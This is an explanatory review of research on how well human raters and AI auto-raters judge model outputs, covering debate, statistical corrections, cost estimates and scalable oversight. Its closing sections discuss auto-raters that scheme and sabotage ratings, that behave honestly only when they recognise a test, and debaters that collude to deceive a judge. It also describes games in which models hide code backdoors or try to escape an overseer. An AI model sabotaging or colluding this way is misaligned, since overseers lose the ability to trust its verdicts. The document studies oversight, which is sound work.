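The final accuracy, 53 out of 92, is still poor and not clearly better than guessing between the two options, which would be right half the time. The low starting point also made improvement easier. The researchers had balanced the sample so that about half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Accuracy in this group rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement after the debate.

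Combining several judges' answers helped somewhat. The researchers afterwards put people who had read the same debate into groups of three. The groups' majority votes were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Discussing the debate with one another didn't improve people's accuracy any further.

Auto-raters working alone scored well above all of these human results. Without reading the debate, GPT-4o was right on 86% of the same kind of question, and the other four large models on 85% to 93%. The models had probably learned the facts in training, while the people had to rely on memory. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct people's beliefs, but a model alone would have given a developer more accurate verdicts on these questions.

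### Why debate helps some AI judges and not others

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, all of them weaker than the debaters. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
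| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Among the AI judges here, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. In other tests, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, and the results were again mixed. Those tests are weaker evidence about ordinary auto-raters, because a model that kept its false belief may only have been following instructions.

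Elasky and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a different kind of debate. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, decides whether it agrees. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge sees only the proposer's defence of its solution.

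The measure is macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The researchers also read some of the transcripts and counted how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem independently.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
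|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by making the judges reject more wrong solutions. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge kept checking the solutions itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. The smaller gpt-oss model mostly summarised what the critic had written. Because a better critic and a judge that kept checking always appeared together, these five pairings can't show which matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt.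 With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own score, so these gains don't show that the judge adds anything to the critic. A developer could use the critic alone as the auto-rater. The critic's first statement produced the whole gain, and the rest of the debate added nothing measurable.

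The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Carro and colleagues compared each judge with its own earlier answer, while Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, which can itself mislead a judge. The debates also gave judges different information. A critic free to agree or disagree usually objects when it has found an error, so its objection is itself evidence. When researchers assign the sides, one debater always argues against the truth, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects.

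The judge's ability to check the arguments also matters. A model can trace how a program handles an input that is supposed to break it, but nobody can verify a claim about the 1970s from a debate transcript alone. The people in the first study probably gained from debate because they knew little to begin with. The large models could already answer most of the questions, so debate could help them only a little and might mislead them.

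### Narrowing a disagreement to one point

A developer can ask two models to find out why they disagree instead of having them argue for opposing answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two strong models start with different answers. In each round, they identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

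In a chemistry question, for example, the models' answers might differ only because one is based on the assumption that a reaction can run backwards. The judge could then focus on that assumption instead of comparing two complete solutions.

The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two strong models was right at the start. The average accuracies, over two pairs of strong models and two weak judges, were:

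| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2 |
| Judge after two independent arguments | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| Better of the two strong models alone | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate. After debate, the judges did no better than chance at choosing between the two answers. But on average, disagreement resolution didn't beat the better of the two strong models. It beat the better model in one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (67.6% against 64.9%), but fell well short in the other, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% against 64.4%).

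The judge contributed little. The strong models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, adopted their answer in 605 of 607. A judge that follows every consensus can't catch a shared wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". The method also lost its advantage over debate when the judges were stronger, perhaps because stronger judges could learn more from debate's conflicting arguments.

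Human raters may find the crux, the step the models disputed, more useful than the answer the models settled on. If raters saw only the crux, they would have just one step to check and no verdict to copy. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this with people.

Zhang and colleagues explain mathematically when several small checks are safer than one large one. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but it also gives the rater another chance to wrongly reject a true one. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and the rater carries out 98% of checks correctly. With five checks, a false claim has less than a 4% chance of passing them all, and a true one has about a 10% chance of failing at least one. With ten checks, the chances are less than 0.2% and about 18%.

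This calculation requires a known minimum chance that each check will expose a false claim, whatever the model does. Random checks can provide that minimum, but it may be tiny. In a schedule with 100 requirements and one conflict, a random check finds the conflict only 1% of the time. A crux directs the rater to a place where an error is more likely to be found, but the models choose the crux, so a dishonest model could steer the rater away from the real error. Jiang and colleagues assume their models are honest.

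Small checks can also be hard to combine. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

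## How should a limited number of human ratings be spent?

How a team should use its human ratings depends on whether it needs every verdict to be right or only the average. Suppose an auto-rater grades 100 answers, wrongly accepting 10 bad ones and wrongly rejecting 10 good ones. Its pass rate is exactly right, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong. An accurate pass rate is enough for comparing two models, but not for deciding which answers to publish.

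People can correct an average of the auto-rater's verdicts by labeling a small random sample and measuring how far off the auto-rater is overall. But they have to look at an item to correct the verdict on it, so it matters a great deal which items they are given.

### Correcting a pass rate for known error rates

Doctors have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for such tests in 1978. It requires the auto-rater's true-positive rate (the share of good outputs it passes) and its false-positive rate (the share of bad outputs it passes). The team estimates both from items that also have human labels.

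true pass rate = (reported pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the true-positive rate is 0.90, the false-positive rate is 0.20, and the auto-rater passes 55% of outputs. The corrected rate is (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 50%. If half the outputs are good, the auto-rater passes 45% of the total correctly and 10% by mistake, matching the 55% observed.

The same auto-rater makes strong models look worse than they are. It would report 83% for a model with a true pass rate of 90%, and 41% for one with a true pass rate of 30%. The gap between the two models would shrink from 60 points to 42.

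The correction removes the bias but can leave a lot of uncertainty, because dividing by 0.70 magnifies any error in the estimated rates. With 200 human labels, half of them on good outputs, the corrected estimate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7.0 points, even if the auto-rater grades an unlimited number of outputs. Averaging 200 human labels without the auto-rater would give a margin of 6.9 points, so using the auto-rater would not make the estimate more precise.

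Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the correction beats human labels alone. By this formula, an auto-rater that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right about 85% of the time before the correction can help. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven auto-raters they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

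Correcting an auto-rater for a known bias still requires some human labels. If an auto-rater prefers longer answers, it may be biased toward length, or the longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that an auto-rater's pairwise comparisons contain no information about how much of the preference is bias, so any correction based on them alone depends on an assumption. A few trusted labels are enough to test that assumption.

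### Prediction-powered inference

Error-rate correction wastes some information, because it uses the human labels only to measure the auto-rater's mistakes and ignores the pass rate in the labelled sample itself. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels more directly:

estimate = auto-rater's average over all items + average of (human label − auto-rater's verdict) on the sample

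If the auto-rater passes 55% of 10,000 outputs, and on 200 randomly chosen ones people pass 49% and the auto-rater 54%, the estimate is 55 − 5 = 50%. The uncertainty has two parts:

variance = variance of the auto-rater's verdicts / number of auto-rated items + variance of the differences / number of human-labelled items

A team can make the first part tiny by auto-rating more outputs, but the second part shrinks only with more human labels or a better auto-rater. PPI therefore helps when the differences vary less than the human labels do, and can make the estimate worse when they vary more. In the example, the human labels have a variance of 0.25 and the differences have a variance of 0.15, so PPI helps. If the true pass rate were 90%, the variances would be 0.09 and 0.105, and the team would do better to ignore the auto-rater.

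A refined version, PPI++, prevents this by giving the auto-rater a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the variance as small as possible. For the example with a 50% pass rate, 200 human labels and an unlimited number of auto-rater verdicts, the formulas give these margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 |
| Error-rate correction | 7.0 |
| PPI | 5.3 |
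| PPI++ | 4.9 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, PPI always has lower variance than error-rate correction. It also shows that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any such method can be.

PPI needs a sample that resembles the outputs the team wants to judge. Suppose the 200 labels come from last month, when the true pass rate was 50%, and this month it is 80%. The auto-rater now reports 76%. PPI subtracts last month's 5 points and gives 71%, which is worse than no correction. Error-rate correction gives (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 80%, the true rate. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

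This argument depends on the auto-rater's error rates staying the same, but they may differ between two models that a team is comparing. Suppose a second model writes more persuasive wrong answers, so that the auto-rater passes 40% of them instead of 20%. Only 45% of the model's answers are right, but the auto-rater passes 62.5%. Correcting that figure with the first model's error rates gives 61%, so the second model appears to be 11 points ahead of the first when it is actually worse.

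Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two auto-raters graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the biology questions, the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates of one auto-rater, Mistral Large, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is close to guessing. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model, at least until they prove stable. This requires more human ratings, which removes much of the advantage of error-rate correction.

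### Why a weaker auto-rater can at best halve the labels

Developers most want cheap evaluation for their newest models, which may be better than any available auto-rater. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a model is better than the auto-rater judging it, the auto-rater can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it rates.

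The proof starts from the correlation (ρ) between the auto-rater's verdicts and the golden labels. No unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth at most 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth at most 526. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the auto-rater's accuracy is no higher than the pass rate of the model it grades. The limit is then 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

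This is because such an auto-rater makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad answers. If a model's true pass rate is 90%, the auto-rater from the earlier example judges 89% of the model's answers correctly, so the limit applies. In every 100 answers, it rejects 8 of the 10 bad ones but also 9 good ones, so most of its rejections are wrong. The formula gives a factor of 1.45, which makes 200 human labels worth about 290.

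An auto-rater can often agree with people and still not reduce the number of human ratings needed. If 90% of answers are good and an auto-rater rejects a random 10%, it agrees with the golden labels 82% of the time and reports the right pass rate on average. But its correlation with the labels is zero, so it saves no human ratings.

The theorem assumes that verdicts are yes or no, that the human-labelled items are a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and doesn't use the items' content. Comparing the auto-rater's accuracy with the model's pass rate also makes sense mainly when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. An auto-rater with a reference answer or a specialised training set may have a much easier task than the model it grades. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

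In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was usually below a factor of two, even when the auto-rater was the stronger model. The exception on MMLU was when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the auto-rater's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, as did sorting items into groups before sampling, but grouping rarely raised the saving above a factor of two at the frontier.

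Later work suggests that the main difficulty is learning the auto-rater's error rates. In the example with a 50% pass rate, a formula in Shen and colleagues implies that 200 human labels and 9,800 auto-rater verdicts would be as precise as about 5,000 human labels if the team already knew both error rates. If it didn't know them, they would be only as precise as about 390. Shen and colleagues' method restricts the error rates to a plausible range estimated from the labelled items. This introduces a little bias, so the theorem doesn't cover the method, but without sorting by confidence it reduced the mean squared error by only about 9% at best.

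### Choosing which verdicts people should check

When individual verdicts matter, human ratings can go first to the items on which the auto-rater has low confidence. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, sending low-confidence sentences to practised raters who had quotations produced about 24 more correct verdicts per 100 sentences. This works only if low confidence identifies items that people can judge better than the auto-rater, and on other tasks it often didn't.

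Routing also leaves the auto-rater's confident mistakes uncorrected, and in the fact-checking study these made up about three quarters of the remaining errors. A random audit of the confident verdicts can't correct many of them, but it lets the team estimate the error rate, which they couldn't do from the confidence scores alone. With an error rate of about 8%, checking 200 verdicts would turn up around 15 mistakes, and the team could conclude that the rate is probably between 4% and 11%. If 300 checks found no mistakes, the team could be about 95% sure that the error rate was below 1%.

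An audit needs better raters than routing does. The crowd majority was less accurate than the auto-rater on sentences where the auto-rater was confident, so most disagreements between them would be the crowd's mistakes. Experts should do the audit, or at least settle the disagreements.

The audit is also necessary for estimating the auto-rater's average accuracy. In the fact-checking study, using only the ratings of low-confidence items would have given 60.5% instead of 87.7%. The team has to estimate accuracy separately for the confident and uncertain groups, then weight each estimate by that group's share of the items.

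Some items deserve a human check even if the auto-rater is confident, because a mistake would be costly. The expected benefit of a check is the improvement in accuracy multiplied by the cost of an error. If a check raises accuracy by 1 percentage point and a mistake costs $10,000, the check is worth $100. If it raises accuracy by 24 points but a mistake costs $10, it is worth $2.40.

High stakes don't make people more accurate, though. If the available raters are less accurate than the auto-rater, replacing its verdicts with theirs leads to more mistakes. When an output could be dangerous, a safer rule is to release it only if both the auto-rater and a person approve it. If the auto-rater misses 20% of dangerous outputs and a person misses 30%, and their mistakes are independent, only 6% get past both. In practice they will tend to miss some of the same outputs, so more than 6% will get through.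 The rule also blocks more harmless outputs.

People can also make the final check after an AI filter. Scale, a company that sells training data, describes this setup in an undated post about its own product. Experts write and review answers to very difficult questions. Two models then solve each question independently and debate any disagreement. A third model gives a verdict, and a person makes the final check. Scale claims that the debate system caught 82% of wrong answers on its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. It also claims that the share of items the final reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1%.

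Using debate as a filter also raised the share of correct answers wrongly flagged, by an average of 29 percentage points. If 90 of 1,000 answers were wrong and these rates applied, the filter would catch about 74 of the wrong answers but also flag at least 264 correct ones, so more than three quarters of its flags would be false. Someone would then have to recheck or discard the flagged answers.

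The fall from 9% to 1% is also hard to interpret. Fewer wrong answers may have reached the reviewer, or the reviewer may have looked less carefully at answers that had already passed the filter. Scale could find out which by mixing in answers it knows to be wrong.

### What a corrected verdict costs

The fact-checking results allow a rough estimate of what routing would cost. Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs and sends 14.6% of them, or 1,460, to people, with six ratings per output, for a total of 8,760 ratings. In the wave with quotations, raters completed 14.8 ratings an hour, so the work would take about 590 hours. At an assumed $15 an hour, it would cost about $8,900. Accuracy would rise from 87.7% to 91.3%, which is 360 more correct verdicts at about $25 each.

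Much of that money pays for repeated ratings of the same items. On the routed sentences, a single practised rater with quotations was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the auto-rater. One rating per item would therefore still gain about 213 correct verdicts, for less than $1,500.

| Human ratings per routed item | Cost | Extra correct verdicts | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, practised raters with quotations | $8,900 | 360 | $25 |
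| 1, practised rater with quotations | $1,480 | 213 | $7 |
| 5.5, first wave without help | $4,800 | 160 | $30 |

The five additional ratings cost about $7,400 and yield roughly 140 to 150 more correct verdicts, or about $50 per additional correct verdict. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong verdict. If raters' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three raters, each 75.1% accurate, would be right 84.5% of the time. The study needed about six ratings to reach that accuracy, presumably because some sentences misled many raters. A company can save some of the money without changing any verdict by stopping once the majority is settled, for example when the first four of six raters agree.

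The raters in the last row worked faster, at 25.2 ratings an hour, but they were less accurate, so each corrected verdict still cost more. The raters with quotations had also had more practice, so these rows alone don't show whether the quotations or the practice helped. But unaided raters also became more accurate between the first wave and a later one, which suggests practice is worth paying for.

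These estimates leave out recruitment, platform fees, the auto-rater's 50 runs per sentence and the golden labels needed to set the threshold. They also apply only if the new outputs are like the ones in the study. The result depends most on how much better people are than the auto-rater on the routed items. If their lead were 5 points instead of 24, the same $8,900 would buy only 73 more correct verdicts, at about $120 each.

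A company with $8,900 to spend could also split it between rating the uncertain items and auditing the confident verdicts. Buying one rating for each routed item would leave about $7,400, enough for 370 expert labels at an assumed $20 each. By using these labels to check a random sample of the confident verdicts, the company could measure an error rate of 8% to within about 3 points. It would get roughly 140 fewer correct verdicts on the uncertain items, but it could estimate how many of the other 8,540 verdicts are wrong. This is probably worthwhile the first time the company uses an auto-rater on a new task, and less so once repeated audits have given similar results.

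## What is left for human raters as auto-raters become more capable?

On a fixed set of items, people have fewer mistakes left to correct as the auto-rater improves. The opportunity, meaning the share of items on which only the human is right, is the product of two numbers:

opportunity = AI error rate × human accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong

In Shi and colleagues' study of eight datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Unaided people were right on 36.7% of those, or 12.7% of all items. If people were still right on 36.7% of a more capable auto-rater's errors, they could add up to 13 percentage points to overall accuracy when the auto-rater is right 65% of the time, but less than 2 points when it is right 95% of the time.

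The table shows the opportunity, in percentage points, for three levels of human accuracy on the AI's mistakes. Raters in the same study were right on about 21% of Sonnet's mistakes when they could see its candidate answers. The 60% level is hypothetical and represents much better raters.

| Auto-rater accuracy | People right on 21% of its mistakes | On 37% | On 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 7.4 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
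| 80% | 4.2 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| 95% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The auto-rater's error rate also caps how much a human rater can improve accuracy. If the auto-rater is right 95% of the time, even a human who never makes a mistake can add only 5 percentage points.

Small opportunities are also hard to measure because the golden labels contain mistakes. Suppose an auto-rater is right on 97% of yes-or-no items and 2% of the labels are wrong. The auto-rater will seem to be wrong on about 5% of the items, but in about two fifths of those cases it will be right and the label wrong. Jain and colleagues expect this kind of research to get harder as good expert labels become more difficult to collect. Shi and colleagues' most common reason for rejecting a dataset was already that a model had nearly solved it.

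### What could keep the opportunity open

As auto-raters improve, developers can give them harder tasks, which raises their error rate again. But this gives human raters more to correct only if the new tasks are harder for the AI than for people. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark study, GPT-5-mini got 71 of 88 questions from Humanity's Last Exam wrong, and people were right on only 5 of those 71. So although the AI's error rate was 81%, human answers could have reduced it by less than 6 percentage points.

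More expert or more practised raters would be right on more of the auto-rater's mistakes, and the fact-checking raters did improve with practice. But the benefit shrinks as the auto-rater improves, while the experts cost the same. Raising people's accuracy on the auto-rater's mistakes from 37% to 60% adds 8 points to the opportunity when the auto-rater is right 65% of the time, but only about 1 point when it is right 95% of the time.

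Assistance could improve along with the models. Elasky and colleagues mention an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but also become better critics. In their own tests, a critic helped the AI judges only in the three pairings with the most capable models. In those pairings, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected correct ones about as often as before.

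Nobody has shown that people would benefit in the same way. A better critic also improves the auto-rater, so a human assisted by the critic has to beat a stronger baseline. Assistance gives people more room to improve on the auto-rater only when it lets them see something the auto-rater misses, for example when the auto-rater finds the right quotation but misreads it.

Finally, mistakes may matter more as they become rarer, because people trust an accurate auto-rater with more important decisions. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 95% and each remaining mistake does seven times as much harm, the opportunity is worth about the same as before. But people still have to find those mistakes, and as the opportunity falls from 13 points to 1.9, the share of items a person could correct falls from about one in 8 to one in 54. Unless the auto-rater's confidence helps identify those items, a team will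 need about seven times as many checks per correction.

### The same people against three models

The obvious experiment would have the same people judge the same items while only the auto-rater changes. No 2026 study designed to test this has turned up. Shi and colleagues' results allow a rough version of it for unaided people, because they compared one set of human verdicts with three models. Adding up their test results for seven of the eight datasets gives these figures, in percent:

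| Model | Model right | Only people right | People right where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56 | 18 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63 | 14 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 12 | 36 |

The eighth dataset is FACTS, on which Qwen scored only 7.9%, presumably because it couldn't search the web.

The opportunity fell by about a third between the weakest model and the strongest, while the error rate fell by less than a quarter. The remaining mistakes were therefore somewhat harder for people too. The household-robot tasks show the same pattern within a single dataset. People were right and the model was wrong on 71 of the 511 tasks with Qwen, which scored 77%, but on only 35 with Gemini, which scored 84%.

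This is far from a controlled test, because the models come from three companies and differ in more than capability. Gemini and Sonnet could search the web on the cultural-knowledge questions, about two fifths of the items, but Qwen apparently couldn't. Without those questions, the opportunity is 17 points for Qwen, 12 for Gemini and 13 for Sonnet, so only the gap between Qwen and the two stronger models is clear. All the datasets were also hard for AI, so they can't show what happens when an auto-rater is right 95% of the time.

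The comparison also provides no evidence about stronger assistants, because Shi and colleagues tested one kind of assistance with Sonnet and another with Gemini and so can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method. For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues' calculation supports the same conclusion as the table. It predicts almost no gain from human raters once GPT-5.6 Sol replaces GPT-4o.

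In HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians tried to improve chatbot answers to medical questions. They succeeded with the answers of older models but not with those of newer ones. This is indirect evidence about human raters, because writing a better answer is a different task from judging one. A physician may spot a dangerous omission in an answer and still not write a version that scores higher overall. The scores also came from rubrics, so an improvement that no criterion covered would not have counted. Still, the physicians were working in their own field, and their advantage over the AI disappeared within a few model generations.

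### When the overseer falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the gap in capability between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. AI models play both roles.

They express capability in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

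chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from visitors' votes. They had models play four games against each other, gave each model a separate rating for each role, and fitted lines that show how skill in a game rises with general ability.

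They used these lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points ahead of it in general ability. The last column shows which side gained more from extra capability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap (%) | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5 | Overseer |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7 | Overseer |
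| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that another model put into a program | 10.0 | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4 | Overseer |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time. The success rates fall further as the gap widens, and the rate for debate approaches 50%.

These estimates already assume the most favourable number of steps, which Engels and colleagues calculated for each game. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next if it passes. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have a 90% chance of success have an 81% chance of both succeeding.

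More capable models aren't always harder to catch. In the code game, they succeeded more often mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. The overseer was no more likely to miss a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. In the role-play, stronger models didn't escape noticeably more often than weaker ones.

Extra intelligence also stops helping on some tasks. Engels and colleagues had models write programs for a simple counting game, and every model above a certain level found the winning strategy. A person who can fully check a short calculation is in a similar position, since a cleverer model can't change whether the sum is correct.

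These numbers are hard to apply to people, who have no Chatbot Arena rating. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and they estimated the success rates from fitted lines instead of observing a whole chain of oversight. They note that the hidden flaws in the code game are often obvious to people, so the 10% figure may be too pessimistic for a human programmer.

Still, the last column shows that in three of the four games, extra capability helped the overseer more than its opponent. A company can take advantage of that by upgrading its auto-rater every few months, but its human raters can't improve nearly as fast.

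### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

If people are no longer capable enough to oversee a model, a second model could do it, provided that it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the mistakes of leading models become more alike as the models improve, which makes this condition harder to meet.

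Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. Unlike some earlier measures, it doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. When two models are choosing between A and B, one might give A a probability of 51% and the other 49%, so their verdicts differ even though their probabilities are almost the same.

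To find out whether this similarity affects grading, the researchers had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult exam questions in their own words. Nine auto-raters marked the answers right or wrong without a reference answer. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how much they knew. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

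All nine auto-raters gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Even with the graded model's accuracy controlled for, the correlation between score and similarity was 0.60 to 0.65 for the smaller auto-raters and 0.35 to 0.45 for those with at least 32 billion parameters. Stronger auto-raters show less of this favouritism, but their mistakes are also more similar to those of the models they grade, which increases the effect of the favouritism that remains.

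The growing similarity may have causes other than similar reasoning. As models improve, faulty answer keys account for more of their apparent mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will both be marked wrong. The measure also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. If one wrong option is especially plausible, even unrelated models will appear similar.

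If different models really do make the same mistakes, people become more valuable relative to a second auto-rater, but they can't necessarily correct more mistakes than before. When every leading model is drawn to the same wrong option, people may be too.

### People know what people want

Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if auto-raters become clearly more accurate. One is that some questions are about human preferences, on which people are right by definition. An auto-rater might predict which of two replies a user prefers, but somebody has to ask her to find out whether the prediction was right. Values also change, and Jain and colleagues doubt that AI will be able to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

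Hired raters aren't the users whose preferences they are trying to guess. On Shi and colleagues' preference dataset, Sonnet guessed the user's choice correctly more often than the human raters did. The human raters did better when the two replies were nearly identical, and were right in 42 of the 67 disagreements where one side was right. On the other pairs, Sonnet was right in 75 of 103 such disagreements. The raters had not seen the earlier conversation that the users had in mind, so the test was hard for both sides.

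People are also inconsistent. Qualified graders gave widely different marks to the same law exam, and the same rater may choose differently on another day. An auto-rater that has learned from thousands of people's choices may well predict the typical preference better than any one of them. But if it always predicts the majority's choice, it hides real disagreement among them.

The argument from preferences is therefore a strong reason to keep asking the people affected what they prefer, but it doesn't justify paying strangers to rate every output. Jain and colleagues add that even if companies used only auto-raters for training, people could still provide the examples that auto-raters learn from, check the results, or write the principles that auto-raters apply.

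### People make different mistakes

A less accurate rater can still be useful if its mistakes differ from those of the model it supervises. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in every 100. An auto-rater that makes mistakes similar to the chatbot's rejects 6 of the wrong answers and 1 of the 90 right ones, so 95% of its verdicts are correct. A person rejects 8 of the wrong answers but also 18 of the right ones, so only 80% of her verdicts are correct.

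This matters most in training, where a model can learn to repeat whatever mistakes its rater accepts. Goel and colleagues studied an extreme case, training strong models on the labels of weaker ones. Across 12 pairs, the strong model gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. The weak supervisors were models, not people, but the result shows that a supervisor can be useful even when it is less accurate than the model it supervises. People did supply different knowledge in Shi and colleagues' study. On each of the eight datasets, they correctly answered some questions that both Sonnet and Gemini had missed.

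The strongest objection is that capable models can persuade people to abandon their independent view. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, one-sided arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 made people far more confident but no more accurate. Separating raters from the assistant is only a partial solution, because they must still read the output they are judging, and training may have made that output convincing. Raters may also consult AI tools on their own, which Xu and colleagues permitted.

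A team therefore has to protect human raters' independence, for example by collecting their verdicts before they see any AI opinion. Independence alone isn't enough, since a coin flip also makes different mistakes from the AI. Raters also need some knowledge of their own, or a source they can check.

### The auto-rater may not be trustworthy

The first two arguments assume that an auto-rater is trying to grade correctly. Jain and colleagues also consider that future models might *scheme*, which means pursuing hidden goals, and sabotage their ratings. A good score on golden labels can't rule this out, because a model that recognises a test could grade honestly only during the test. Engels and colleagues point out that debate relies on the debaters really opposing each other, and that advanced models might instead work together to deceive the judge.

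People can be dishonest too, but organisations have a lot of experience in deciding whom to trust with important decisions and in guarding against those who abuse that trust. They have very little experience of doing this with AI. As auto-raters become more accurate, people will have fewer honest mistakes to correct, but this reason for keeping them will remain, because a more capable model would probably be better at hiding sabotage.

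Keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee that anyone is checking, though. If an auto-rater is wrong once in 100 verdicts, a human rater who reviews 15 an hour will see a mistake about once every seven hours. After a few weeks of agreeing, she may approve verdicts without reading them properly. Shi and colleagues cite research on *automation complacency*, which found that people monitor a machine least carefully when they trust it most.

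Careful raters may not notice sabotage either. Shi and colleagues' unaided raters judged only about 61% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts correctly, and Sonnet did slightly better. People who are worse than the auto-rater at detecting sabotage can't do much on their own to ensure that it rates honestly, although their verdicts may still reveal some of what it misses or hides.

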